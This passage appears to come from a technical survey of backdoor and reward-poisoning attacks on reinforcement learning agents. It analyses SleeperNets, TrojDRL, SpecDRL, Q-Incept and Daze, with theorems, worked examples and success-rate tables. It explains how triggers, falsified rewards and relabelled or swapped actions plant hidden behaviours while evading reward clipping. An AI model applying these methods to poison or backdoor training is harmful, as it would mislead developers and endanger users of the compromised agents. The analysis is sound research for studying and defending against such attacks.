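| Safety Car | accelerate | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Trade BTC | bet everything on a fall | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
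| Q*bert | move right | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Breakout | move right | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |

A fixed bonus did well where one bad action does little lasting harm. The trading agent, for example, can reverse its bet the next day. On Highway Merge, the agent is supposed to merge left, and merging right at the wrong moment can cause a collision. The target action then leads to much lower future rewards, as in the first counterexample.

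The table reports each attack's best setting, which somewhat favours SleeperNets because Rathbun and colleagues tried at least six settings of it on each task and only two of TrojDRL-W. This matters most for benign return on Safety Car, where SleeperNets ranged from 74% to 97% depending on the setting and TrojDRL-W scored 78% and 81%. The difference in success rates is more convincing, since SleeperNets reached 100% on Safety Car with all six settings.

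In a rough test from the experiments, subtracting the future made a large difference on Car Racing. With c set to 10, the success rate rose from 22% when α was 0 to 74% when it was 0.5 and 100% when it was 1. The agent always kept at least 94% of its normal return.

The explanation is different on Highway Merge. With α at 0, SleeperNets gives the same fixed reward at the triggered step as TrojDRL-W, and it still did far better:

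| Fixed reward c on Highway Merge | SleeperNets with α = 0 | TrojDRL-W |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 11.4% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 30.6% |
| 40 | 100% | 57.2% |

The advantage on this task must therefore come mainly from the other two differences between the attacks, which are the correction one step earlier and the addition of the trigger after the agent has acted. Rathbun and colleagues credit the outer-loop attacker in general, and their experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences. Either way, the Highway Merge result is better evidence for the value of waiting than for that of dynamic rewards.

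Highway Merge also shows how far training can fall short of the theorems. The theorems hold at any poisoning rate above zero, but the success rate was 1.1% when the attacker poisoned 0.1% of steps, and rose to 95.1% at 0.25%. TrojDRL-W needed ten times that poisoning rate to exceed 90% success, and the agent then lost 11% of its normal return. When SleeperNets poisoned 5% of steps, the benign return fell to 77.4% on average, although the second theorem predicts no loss for an optimal agent.

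The theorems' rule, which sets α to 1, didn't guarantee success either. When c was 5, the average success rate on Highway Merge was 33.5%, with a standard deviation of 57.7 points. One complete success and two failures in three runs would give figures like these.

Once a backdoor works, the attacker can stop poisoning until it weakens. Rathbun and colleagues did this for every attack they tested, leaving a step unpoisoned whenever the success rate was 100%. SleeperNets benefited most because it often reached 100% early in training. Its poisoning rate fell to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on the trading task. However, the attacker must measure the success rate during training. SleeperNets' triggers never appear during play, so its attacker would have to run the agent's network on triggered observations, which requires more access than editing the data.

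### Is control of actions unnecessary?

Rathbun and colleagues conclude that control of actions is "unnecessary for a successful attack". Their results support this for the six tasks they tested, and so does the theory. If the attacker can cancel out the value of any future with a false reward, forcing an action makes the agent try it more often but does not make the action more valuable.

Trying the target action more often can still help the attacker, but the experiments don't measure how much. They leave out the strong version of TrojDRL, so they can't show whether an attacker who controlled actions would need fewer poisoned steps or smaller rewards. Every task also had a short list of possible actions, because Rathbun and colleagues converted continuous controls such as steering into separate choices. A short list makes the target action easier to find by chance. In the later simulator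 study, Rathbun and colleagues report that Daze, which overrides executed actions, outperformed SleeperNets on tasks with continuous actions.

The claim also depends on the assumption that false rewards can be any size. The amount the attacker has to subtract grows with the discounted value of the agent's future rewards. In the driving example, the false reward for going forward is −9 when γ is 0.9 and −99 when γ is 0.99, even though no real reward is larger than 1. A fixed reward may have to be just as extreme. The bonus of 40 on Highway Merge is more than twice what an agent earned there in a whole episode (about 15) in Rathbun and colleagues' later *Adversarial Inception* experiments. In the same experiments, real rewards on Q*bert lay between 0 and 1, while false rewards from SleeperNets and TrojDRL ranged from −5 to 6.

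### SpecDRL: keeping values consistent

In 2026, *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced SpecDRL, an outer-loop attack that tries to make dynamic poisoning harder to notice. SleeperNets chooses the steps to poison at random, while SpecDRL poisons the steps that two measures rank as most influential. These are the total reward still to come in the episode and the temporal-difference error, which actor-critic algorithms use as a one-step advantage estimate. SpecDRL also hides the trigger in the parts of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive.

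The attack then calculates false rewards that keep the agent's value estimates consistent to within a small tolerance, ε, and limits how much those rewards can change the return. SleeperNets' correction has a similar purpose, but SpecDRL makes consistency an explicit constraint. On 12 Atari tasks, SpecDRL succeeded nearly 100% of the time, planted the backdoor faster and preserved the agent's normal performance. Atari is a fairly easy test, since attacks using a fixed bonus also succeeded nearly 100% of the time on both Atari games in the SleeperNets comparison.

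An attack that limits the change in returns can still be visible in the individual rewards. In the driving example, false rewards of 10 and −9 leave the return just before the trigger unchanged, so a developer who checked only that return would find nothing wrong. Checking the individual rewards would show both values, which the task can never produce.

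## What bounded rewards take away

Rewards that a task can never produce are easy to notice and remove. Much learning software already clips or rescales every reward to a fixed range, even when no one suspects an attack. An attacker who expects this must use bounded rewards, which are false rewards within the range of the task's real ones.

### One reward against a whole future

Rathbun and colleagues show the effect in *Adversarial Inception* with a version of the single-decision task they had used against fixed bonuses. The target action ends the episode with no reward, while the other leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent earns 1 at every later step. When γ is 0.9, the other action is worth

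0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9

The attacker adds the trigger to the starting observation and wants the agent to end the episode. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker can at most reward the target action with 1 and the other action with 0. The target action is then worth 1, and the other action is still worth 9. The attack fails whenever γ is at least 1/2. Dynamic reward poisoning does no better, because clipping removes the large negative reward it relies on, and forcing the agent to take the target action changes neither value.

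Without the bound, the fixed bonus and penalty of just over 4.5 calculated earlier would be enough. With it, an attack can still succeed if the target action does little harm. If real rewards lie between L and U, the rewards for the target action and any other action can differ by at most U − L. The attack therefore succeeds in a triggered state only if the target action reduces the agent's discounted future reward by less than U − L. If Prosper gave its reward only once, the other action would be worth 0.9 and the attack would work. If it gave the reward twice, the other action would be worth 1.71 and the attack would fail. In Breakout, keeping the paddle still for one step seldom reduces future reward, and SleeperNets still reached 100% success there when Rathbun and colleagues kept its rewards within the normal range.

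### Rewards alone, actions alone, and both

Rangi and colleagues study an attacker who uses no trigger and wants the agent to learn a target policy. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. The attack succeeds if, according to the falsified data, the target policy earns strictly more than any policy that departs from it, at every step and in every state. The attacker can change rewards, replace the agent's actions before they reach the environment, or both.

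Another important assumption is that the attacker changes nothing when the agent does what the target policy prescribes. A successful attack makes the agent follow the target policy nearly all the time, so even a small change at each of those steps would make the attack's total cost grow in proportion to T.

The proof that reward changes alone can fail uses a task with two states and two actions, stay and switch. Episodes last two steps, and the target policy is to stay in both states. The real rewards are:

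| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Under the target policy, an agent that starts in state 1 stays twice and earns 0.5. The attacker can cut the reward for switching from 1 to 0, but it must leave the 0.6 reward for staying in state 2 unchanged, because the target policy prescribes that action. An agent that switches first and then stays in state 2 therefore earns at least 0.6, more than it would under the target policy. To prevent this, the attacker would have to make the reward for switching lower than −0.1, which the bound forbids.

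An attacker who can only swap actions does slightly better. When the agent chooses to switch in state 1, the attacker has the environment carry out "stay" instead. The agent remains in state 1 and earns 0.25 twice, the same as under the target policy. Rangi and colleagues count this tie as a failure because the target policy has to be strictly better. It is a narrower failure than the other one because the agent has no reason to avoid the target policy.

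With both powers, the attacker can always succeed. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0, so the agent ends up where the target action would have taken it, but without the reward. In the example, switching first now earns 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, compared with 0.5 for staying twice.

The cost of this attack follows from the agent's own skill at learning. Let m be the smallest average reward that any target action earns. In the falsified data, each departure from the target policy loses the agent at least m. A good learner's total loss, its regret, grows only like √T, so

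number of departures × m ≤ regret

and the number of departures also grows like √T. (It grows with H too, at a rate that depends on the algorithm.) Each departure costs the attacker one swapped action and a reward change of at most 1. Over a million episodes √T is 1,000, so the share of steps the attacker has to alter shrinks as training goes on. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the task. One who does know it can report a reward just below what the target action would have earned, which is less conspicuous than 0.

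No attack can do this to every good learner with much less total change. Rangi and colleagues cite an existing algorithm, BARBAR-RL, whose regret is about √T + C² when the attacker's changes add up to C. If C is far below √T, the regret per episode still approaches zero, and the agent does not settle on a bad policy.

When rewards are unbounded, reward changes are enough by themselves. At each departure, the attacker reports a reward so low that no future could make up for it. They don't have to know where each action leads. They estimate the average rewards from what they see, then assume the worst case, in which the departure leads to the largest rewards in the task and the target action to the smallest. At step h the false reward is

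target action's reward − (H − h) × (largest reward − smallest reward) − ε

where each reward is a cautious estimate of an average and ε is a safety margin. At the first step of the example, once the estimates are accurate, this comes to 0.25 − 0.75 − ε, or just under −0.5. An attacker who knew the transitions could stop just below −0.1. The total cost again grows like √T, with an extra factor of H because longer episodes require larger penalties.

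Bandits lack this protection because an attacker can make the target arm look best by cutting every other arm's reward to 0, as long as the target arm's average reward is above 0. In reinforcement learning, the same attack can fail because the agent may accept a reward of 0 now to get higher rewards later.

### Which tasks resist

One example is enough to prove that an attacker cannot always succeed by changing rewards alone, but a small change to that example can make the attack work. If staying in state 2 earned 0.4 instead of 0.6, the detour would earn as little as 0.4, less than the target policy's 0.5, and the attack would succeed. The theorem therefore doesn't show how common resistant tasks are or how to recognise one.

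Zhang and colleagues had given a partial answer for agents that use Q-learning. They limit the size of each change to Δ instead of limiting the range of the rewards. If every reward is wrong by at most Δ, the learned action values eventually lie within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true ones. The attacker can therefore lower the best action by that amount and raise the target action by the same amount, but no more. Let G be the largest advantage in true value that the best action has over the target action in any state. The attack must fail if

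Δ < (1 − γ)G/2

and Zhang and colleagues construct an attack that works if

Δ > (1 + γ)G/2

In the Prosper task, G is 9 when γ is 0.9, so the thresholds are 0.45 and 8.55, and neither result applies in the wide range between them. An attacker willing to spoil the agent's normal behaviour can subtract Δ from every reward on the path through Prosper, which lowers the path's value to 9 − 10Δ, and add Δ to the reward for ending the episode. This attack succeeds once Δ exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82, which is the true threshold for this task. A backdoor attacker, who can't change the rewards in Prosper, needs changes of more than 4.5.

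The attacker with no trigger could also succeed here with bounded rewards, by reporting 0 throughout Prosper and a small bonus for ending the episode. So a backdoor attack with bounded rewards fails on the Prosper task, but an attack on the whole policy can still work. However, the real reward for ending the episode is 0, so the attacker would have to add the bonus in every episode, and the total amount of poisoning would grow in proportion to T.

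For linear bandits, Wang and colleagues found an exact test in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* They call a bandit attackable if, for every learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, some attack can make it pick the target arm in nearly every round at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. Their example has three arms, each described by two numbers:

| Arm | Description | Real reward with weights (1, 1) | Reward with weights (w, 1) |
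|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + w |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − w |

The learner is given the arms' descriptions and has to estimate the weights. It picks the target arm almost all the time, so changing that arm's reward would require changing rewards in almost every round, which the attacker can't do. The learner will therefore estimate the second weight correctly as 1, and the attacker can only distort its estimate of the first weight, w. But the other two arms' rewards add up to 4 for any w, so at least one of them always appears to be 2 or more. The target arm's reward is only 1, so the attack fails. If the third arm didn't exist, the attacker could make w appear to be −2, and the second arm's reward would appear to be 0.

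Attacks can fail here because the learner fits one set of weights to all the arms' rewards, so lowering its estimate for one arm can raise its estimate for another. An ordinary bandit learner avoids this link by estimating each arm separately. Wang and colleagues show that ordinary bandits are always attackable if the attacker can lower rewards far enough.

### A test for linear decision processes

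*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this test to tasks where actions affect the future. The paper studies linear decision processes, in which d numbers called features, φ(s, a), describe each state-action pair. The expected reward at step h is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a)·θₕ, and so is the probability of each next state, with its own weights. Any task with finitely many states and actions fits this description if each pair has its own feature.

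The test looks for false reward weights θₕ† that make the target policy best by the largest possible margin ε. They must meet three conditions:

1. At every step and in every state that the target policy visits, the target action's value is at least ε higher than any other action's.
2. The rewards for the target policy's own actions in those states don't change: φ·θₕ† = φ·θₕ.
3. The weights are not too large: the length of θₕ† is at most √d.

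The task is attackable for that target policy if and only if the largest possible ε is positive. Finding this maximum is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

Half of the proof follows Rangi and colleagues' reasoning for their bound on the amount of poisoning. With a positive margin, the agent loses at least ε each time it departs from the target policy, so a good learner departs rarely and the attacker seldom has to alter rewards. For the other half, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need a learner that a small amount of poisoning cannot mislead. They use LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that favours actions it is uncertain about, with a regularisation term that grows during training to keep the estimated weights small. If a small amount of poisoning made this learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode, true rewards would dominate its data about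 that policy. Its estimates would then amount to a solution of the program, contradicting the assumption that none exists.

The two-state task shows how sensitive the result is to the details. Each of its four state-action pairs has its own reward, so an attacker can set the false rewards separately. The table gives the largest margin when false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, except in the last row.

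| Version of the task | Largest margin | Attackable? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with episodes starting in either state | −0.1 | no |
| Staying in state 2 earns 0.4 | 0.1 | yes |
| Every episode starts in state 1 | 0.25 | yes |
| Original, but false rewards can go down to −0.2 | 0.1 | yes |

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also calculate −0.1 for Rangi and colleagues' example. But their third condition limits only the overall size of the weights, and in this example it would permit a reward of −0.2. Anyone who uses the test to study bounded rewards has to add the bound as a condition.

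The third row shows a weakness in Rangi and colleagues' assumption. If every episode starts in state 1, an agent that follows the target policy never reaches state 2. The attacker can falsify the reward for staying in state 2 and has to do so only when the agent strays there, which becomes rare. Rangi and colleagues forbid this change because staying is the target action in that state. Their argument about how much tampering an attack requires doesn't justify the restriction, since it applies only to states that the agent keeps visiting.

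An attacker who doesn't know the task can still attack it, but must corrupt the rewards more. In the two-stage attack proposed by Wang and colleagues, the attacker first falsifies rewards so that the target arm looks best, and records the arm's real rewards as the learner picks it. The attacker then runs the test on estimates from these rewards and, if it is positive, starts the lasting attack. Against LinUCB, a common algorithm for linear bandits, the total corruption over T rounds grows like T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues obtain the same rate for linear decision processes with a similar method, under several additional assumptions about the learner and about which states the agent can reach.

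### How well the test predicts attacks

Few realistic tasks are exactly linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a method called CTRL to learn features that make a task approximately linear. Because the learning is partly random, repeated runs on the same task produced different features, and the test classified some versions as attackable and others as not. For each task, they collected 100 versions of each kind, attacked them all, and checked after up to 20,000 episodes whether the agent had learned the target behaviour.

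| Task | Target behaviour | Judged attackable: agent learned it | Judged not attackable: agent didn't learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, a running robot | run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | hold the pendulum out to the right | 97% | 93% |

The attacker's total poisoning similarly levelled off in every version that the test classified as attackable, and kept rising in 92% to 95% of the others.

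The test therefore predicts the outcome well, but its result applies to a set of features, not to the task itself. The running robot was judged attackable with some sets of features and not with others, so these results do not show whether training one is safe. Even in the versions judged not attackable, between 7% and 12% of the agents learned the target behaviour.

Errors in the inputs can also change the verdict. In a separate experiment on artificial tasks with 20 states and five actions, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues added random noise to the reward weights. When the original margin was more than 0.1 from zero, the verdict stayed the same at least 98% of the time. For margins closer to zero, agreement fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed a verdict, but even a little noise in the features, the part that CTRL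 has to learn, often did.

### What the results assume about observations

In all the theorems about target policies and arms, the attacker does not change the agent's observations. The impossibility results therefore apply to the reward editor, who has fewer permissions than a weak attacker. A weak attacker who can falsify observations freely can avoid the limit by inventing events, like the car crash described earlier.

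For example, suppose the agent switches in state 1 of the two-state task. The environment moves it to state 2, but the attacker shows it state 1 again and reports a reward of 0. If the agent then stays, the true reward is 0.6, but the attacker changes it to 0.25. In the agent's data, switching gave a reward of 0 and led back to state 1, which is what the agent would have learned from Rangi and colleagues' combined attack. Switching first therefore appears to be worth 0.25, while staying twice appears to be worth 0.5. Every false reward is within the bounds, and the environment carries out every action the agent chooses.

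This deception takes more work than swapping an action. The attacker has to keep it up until the episode ends, so one departure can require changes at up to H steps. The total still grows like √T because departures remain rare. If transitions are random, the attacker also needs a good model of where the target action would have led, whereas an attacker who swaps actions gets the right next state from the environment.

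Rathbun and colleagues' result covers an attacker who alters observations, but the attacker can only add the trigger to a share β of them and can't change which state comes next. Rewards for steps between untriggered states must also be true. In the Prosper task, an agent that ignores the target action therefore then sees Prosper as it is and collects its real rewards, so the other action keeps its value of 9.

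Suppose instead that the attacker could hide Prosper for a while. Each time the agent sees the trigger and refuses the target action, the attacker shows it a series of invented observations, a different one at each step, and reports a reward of 0 every time. After n such steps, the agent sees Prosper again and earns its real rewards. From the start, those remaining rewards are worth

γⁿ⁺¹/(1 − γ)

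The target action becomes the better choice once this falls below 1, the bonus for taking it. The attacker has to hide Prosper for 21 steps when γ is 0.9 and for 458 steps when γ is 0.99. The agent's ordinary behaviour need not suffer, because it sees the invented observations only right after the trigger.

A limit on how many observations the attacker can alter makes this difficult. Each refusal requires altering 22 steps when γ is 0.9, including the one with the trigger, and 459 when γ is 0.99. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attacker could cause one refusal in every 4,400 training steps in the first case and one in every 91,800 in the second. A limit on how much of each observation the attacker can change would make it harder still, since a neural network may assign nearly the same value to Prosper with a small mark in the corner as to Prosper without one.

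## Which kinds of control over actions add strength

Two results about bounded rewards seem to conflict. Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change rewards and replace the agent's actions can always succeed. In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues prove that forcing an agent to take the target action does not raise that action's value, so the attack can still fail.

Both results are correct because the two attackers replace different actions. Rangi and colleagues' attacker changes only the executed action, so the agent attributes the outcome to the action it chose. The attacker in *Adversarial Inception*, like TrojDRL's strong attacker, changes the recorded action to match the executed one.

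An agent estimates an action's value from the outcomes recorded under that action. If the recorded action always matches the executed one, those outcomes did follow from the action, and only false rewards and observations can distort the estimate. Controlling actions therefore changes the estimate only if the attacker can make the recorded and executed actions differ.

### One step under six attacks

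The Prosper task from the previous section shows the difference. When γ is 0.9, ending the episode at the start is worth 0 and continuing to Prosper is worth 9. The attacker wants the agent to end the episode when it sees the trigger, but can only use false rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent sees the trigger and chooses to continue.

| Attack | Chosen | Executed | Recorded | Value credited to ending | Value credited to continuing |
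|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rewards only (weak attacker) | continue | continue | continue | 1 | 9 |
| Forced action, false rewards (TrojDRL's strong attack) | continue | end | end | 1 | 9 |
| Swapped action, false rewards | continue | end | continue | 1 | 0 |
| Relabelled action, false rewards (Q-Incept) | continue | continue | end | 10 | 9 |
| Swapped action, real rewards | continue | end | continue | 0 | 0 |
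| Random action, real rewards (Daze) | continue | random | continue | 9 | 4.5 |

Forcing gives the agent more examples of ending the episode, but each example earns a return of only 1. If half of the recorded actions at the marked start are "end" and half are "continue", the state has a value of 5 and ending has an advantage of −4, so every forced example makes the target action less likely. Forcing increases exploration, but this only helps the attacker if the target action earns more than the agent expects from that state.

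The proof in *Adversarial Inception* uses only this one task, and forcing actions can have an indirect effect in others. If the agent will see the trigger again, the attacker can force it to take a harmful action then too, which lowers the value of any action that leads to many more steps. The effect is small at low poisoning rates. For example, if the attacker could also force the agent to end the episode from Prosper, and did so on 0.5% of steps, the value of continuing would fall only from 9 to about 8.6.

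Swapping the action in transit is far more powerful. Both choices now end the episode, so the agent loses no future reward by choosing the target action, and only the immediate rewards matter. (The bonus of 1 for ending would break the rule that Rangi and colleagues set for their attacker, who leaves the target action's reward alone. They assume instead that every action's average reward is above 0, which is enough for the target action to win.)

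A swap does damage during training because it ends a good episode early. Relabelling the stored action avoids this. The agent continues to Prosper and earns its rewards, and the attacker then changes the recorded action to ending the episode. With a bonus of 1, ending appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 9 for continuing.

### How Q-Incept chooses what to relabel

In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues propose an attack called Q-Incept. They first analyse an ideal version that works inside the environment. When the agent chooses the target action in a marked state, the environment executes the best available action instead. The target action therefore gets credit for what follows the best action, however harmful the target action itself would have been.

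They prove two theorems about this version:

1. In every marked state, and for any policy, the target action has the highest value.
2. A policy is optimal in the normal states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

The proofs make the same assumptions about triggers as those for SleeperNets, and the attacker must also know the true value of every action.

The ideal attacker adds a bonus to the reward for the target action and subtracts the bonus's discounted value from the reward one step earlier, so that normal states keep their values. Both rewards must stay within the bounds, which limits the bonus. With a minimum reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, an earlier reward of 0.3 lets the attacker subtract 0.3 and add a bonus of 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. If the earlier reward was 0, the attacker can't add a bonus. The target action can then only tie with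 the best action, which may happen often in games where most rewards are 0. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that no other action has a higher value. The figures of 10 and 9 are based on the assumption that the attacker can add the full bonus.

The practical attack works on stored episodes:

1. The agent plays without interference, and the attacker notes the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
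2. The attacker trains a separate DQN on the agent's unpoisoned experience to estimate the value of each action.
3. The attacker samples a share β of the steps, favouring those where the agent's action was much better or much worse than average.
4. The attacker adds the trigger to each of these steps. If the agent's action was better than average, the attacker changes the recorded action to the target action.
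5. The attacker sets the reward to the highest value seen if the recorded action is now the target action, and to the lowest if it isn't.
6. The attacker adjusts the reward one step earlier, as far as the bounds allow.

The attacker can also use bad outcomes. If the agent took a harmful action other than the target, the attacker leaves the recorded action unchanged, and the agent learns that ignoring the trigger leads to bad results. On most tasks, the attack relabelled about half of the steps it poisoned.

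Ma and colleagues attribute UNIDOOR's success partly to more frequent target actions, but relabelling may also explain part of it. When UNIDOOR changes a recorded action to the target action, it records the results of the agent's real action under the target action. Those results are usually better than the results of a harmful action.

### Q-Incept with bounded rewards

Rathbun and colleagues compared Q-Incept with SleeperNets and the forced-action version of TrojDRL on seven tasks. All three attacks had to keep false rewards within the range of the real rewards seen so far. The table gives average attack success rates over five training runs with PPO, at the higher of two poisoning rates.

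| Task | Target action | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, forced actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
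| Highway Merge | merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Forcing actions did not make up for the limit on rewards. On Q*bert and Safety Car, TrojDRL did worse than SleeperNets, which changes no actions. On Frogger, raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.3% cut SleeperNets' success from 46% to 0% and TrojDRL's from 44% to 4%. This is likely because moving down at the wrong moment can lose the game immediately, so each extra marked step gave the agent more evidence against that move.

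Breakout was easy for every attack because doing nothing there seldom does harm. Q-Incept's lead was also unclear on Pacman at the lower rate of 0.1%, where it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 43% for SleeperNets and 49% for TrojDRL. The standard deviations were 30 to 46 points. Q-Incept's agents also scored less in normal play in that test, averaging 457 compared with 585 for SleeperNets. On the other tasks, benign return was usually about the same for all the attacks.

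CAGE-2, in which the agent defends a simulated computer network, was much harder. Q-Incept succeeded only 31% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but 93% at 1% and 100% at 1.5%. SleeperNets and TrojDRL succeeded less than 6% of the time even at a poisoning rate of 2%. Rathbun and colleagues suspect the task was difficult because it has many actions and doing nothing is never the best one.

On Highway Merge, all real rewards are positive, so the attacker can't give a penalty, and a crash ends the episode. The agent also learns the task faster than the attacker's DQN can. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a network they had already trained on the task, the success rate rose from 62% to 93%. Poor value estimates therefore caused most of the shortfall, but this stronger attacker needs access to the task beforehand.

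The most direct evidence about relabelling comes from a version of Q-Incept that chose steps and set rewards in the same way but left the recorded actions alone, which makes its attacker weak. On CAGE-2, this version's success rate never rose above 5%, compared with 93% for the full attack, so control of the recorded action accounts for almost the entire result on this task. The difference would probably be smaller on other tasks. By the end of training on CAGE-2, Q-Incept was relabelling about 87% of the steps it poisoned, far more than on the other tasks. If doing nothing is never the best move on CAGE-2, a weak attacker also has few good examples of that action to poison.

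Q-Incept needed little poisoning on easier tasks. On Q*bert it still succeeded 98% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.03%, but only 21% at 0.01%. Against DQN on Q*bert, it succeeded 93% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. For that test the attacker altered transitions after the agent drew them from the replay buffer, because relabelled transitions can go out of date as the agent's policy changes.

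### Changing actions but not rewards

Unlike the reward editor, the attacker that Liu and Lai study can swap executed actions but can't change rewards or observations. It wants the agent to learn a target policy, so it leaves the target action alone and replaces any other action with the worst one available. The agent then attributes the result to the action it chose.

Suppose a car can drive forward, brake or turn off the road, with values of 10, 5 and −1. If the environment turns the car off the road whenever the agent chooses forward, driving forward appears to be worth −1 and braking becomes the best choice. But the attacker can't teach the agent to turn off the road, because there is no worse action to swap in. Liu and Lai therefore require that, in every state and at every step,

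V†(s) > minₐ Q†(s, a)

where V† and Q† are the values under the target policy. In other words, some action must always be worse than the target action.

The Prosper task violates this condition, so the swap with real rewards ends in a tie at 0. The two-state task that Rangi and colleagues use to show that swapping actions can fail also violates it, since staying is the worse action in both states. False rewards let the attacker break such ties.

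When the condition holds, the agent's regret limits the number of swaps, as in Rangi and colleagues' combined attack. An attacker who knows the task needs at most regret/Δ swaps, where Δ is the smallest difference between the two sides of the inequality. An attacker who doesn't know the task has to find the worst actions by trial and error. In Rangi and colleagues' LCB-H attack, the attacker does this by replacing most departures with the target action and using the rest to try the action that might be worst according to the data so far. These trials happen once in every H departures on average, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

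Liu and Lai tested LCB-H on a small simulated task with ten states, five actions and a billion episodes of ten steps each. Against three learning algorithms, the number of swaps grew only logarithmically with the number of steps. The experiment is better evidence here than the theorem, because with these settings the theorem's upper limit on swaps is more than the ten billion steps in the whole experiment.

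Liu and Lai also describe an exchange attack that doesn't need the condition. Whenever the agent chooses the target action, the environment executes the optimal one, and vice versa. Even the worst policy then appears to be the best. They reject this attack because once the agent has learned the target policy, the attacker has to intervene at almost every step, and the agent loses no reward, since the environment keeps executing optimal actions.

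These objections matter much less for a backdoor. The attacker needs the exchange only on marked steps, and the harm comes after training, when the exchange stops and the environment actually executes the target action. The ideal version of Q-Incept uses half of this exchange, executing the best action when the agent chooses the target action. The practical version gets a similar effect by editing the record.

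### Daze: a simulator that ignores the agent

Daze, the attack from the simulator study, plants a backdoor by changing executed actions. The attacker owns the simulator but can't see or change the rewards, so SleeperNets and Q-Incept wouldn't work. Rathbun and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know what task the developer will choose.

The attack relies on the fact that acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any task:

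1. The simulator adds the trigger to the observation on a share β of steps.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does nothing. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
3. If the agent responds with any other action, the simulator ignores it and executes random actions for several steps. Another mark in the observation shows that the agent is "dazed".
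4. The simulator returns to normal.

The developer's code calculates the correct reward for every outcome. In the earlier driving example, going forward is worth 10, and turning right, the target action, takes the car off the road for a reward of −1. If the agent goes forward when it sees the trigger, and the simulator picks one of the two actions at random, the result is worth (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 on average. With two random steps it is worth about 2. If the agent chooses to turn right, the simulator doesn't move the car, and the agent can keep driving normally. During training, it never experiences the crash that turning right will cause afterwards.

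Rathbun and colleagues assume that random behaviour is never part of an optimal policy. More exactly, for any policy that does no better than a random choice in some state, there must be another policy that beats random choice everywhere and has a higher value in every state. They then prove that:

1. Any policy that is optimal in the poisoned task takes the target action in every marked state.
2. Any such policy is also optimal in the original task.

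The attack can still work when a task violates the assumption. For example, choosing at random between two equally long paths to a destination does no harm, but the dazed agent will usually soon reach a state where random actions are harmful. With continuous actions, the theorems only require the agent to come within a set distance of the target action.

### How well Daze worked

The first tests used three MuJoCo tasks with continuous actions: a running robot, a hopping robot and a robot arm. The target action set every motor to −1, and an attempt succeeded if every motor was within 0.2 of that value. Rathbun and colleagues adapted SleeperNets and TrojDRL to continuous actions by making the false reward depend on the distance from the target. They did not adapt Q-Incept, which needs to pick the best action from a list.

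| Task | Daze | SleeperNets, adapted | TrojDRL, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 3.3% | 20.3% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 7.5% | 25.6% |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 0% | 65.5% |

Agents poisoned by Daze kept 94% of their normal return on Half-Cheetah and all of it on the other two tasks. TrojDRL did badly on these tasks even though it could force actions, so rare target actions can't have been its only problem. But the adaptations were new, and a better one might narrow the gap.

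Every attack added the trigger to 1% of steps, but Daze also interfered while the agent was dazed, which affected another 2% of steps on Half-Cheetah and 0.2% to 0.3% on the other tasks. Rathbun and colleagues say that higher poisoning rates did not help the other attacks. The length of the punishment mattered more than the number of triggers. On Hopper, with triggers on 1% of steps, Daze's success rate rose from 40% with the shortest punishment to 96% with one 16 times as long. Daze was more effective against TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, with success rates of at least 99.5% on all three tasks.

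On Atari games, Daze did about as well as attacks with full control of rewards. Comparing these results with those in *Adversarial Inception*, both at a 0.3% poisoning rate, shows how much SleeperNets and TrojDRL depend on rewards outside the normal range.

| Game | Daze | SleeperNets, unbounded | SleeperNets, bounded | TrojDRL, unbounded | TrojDRL, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 88.2% | 22.5% |
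| Frogger | 99.9% | 100% | 0% | 95.7% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 100% | 11.3% | 98.6% | 13.5% |

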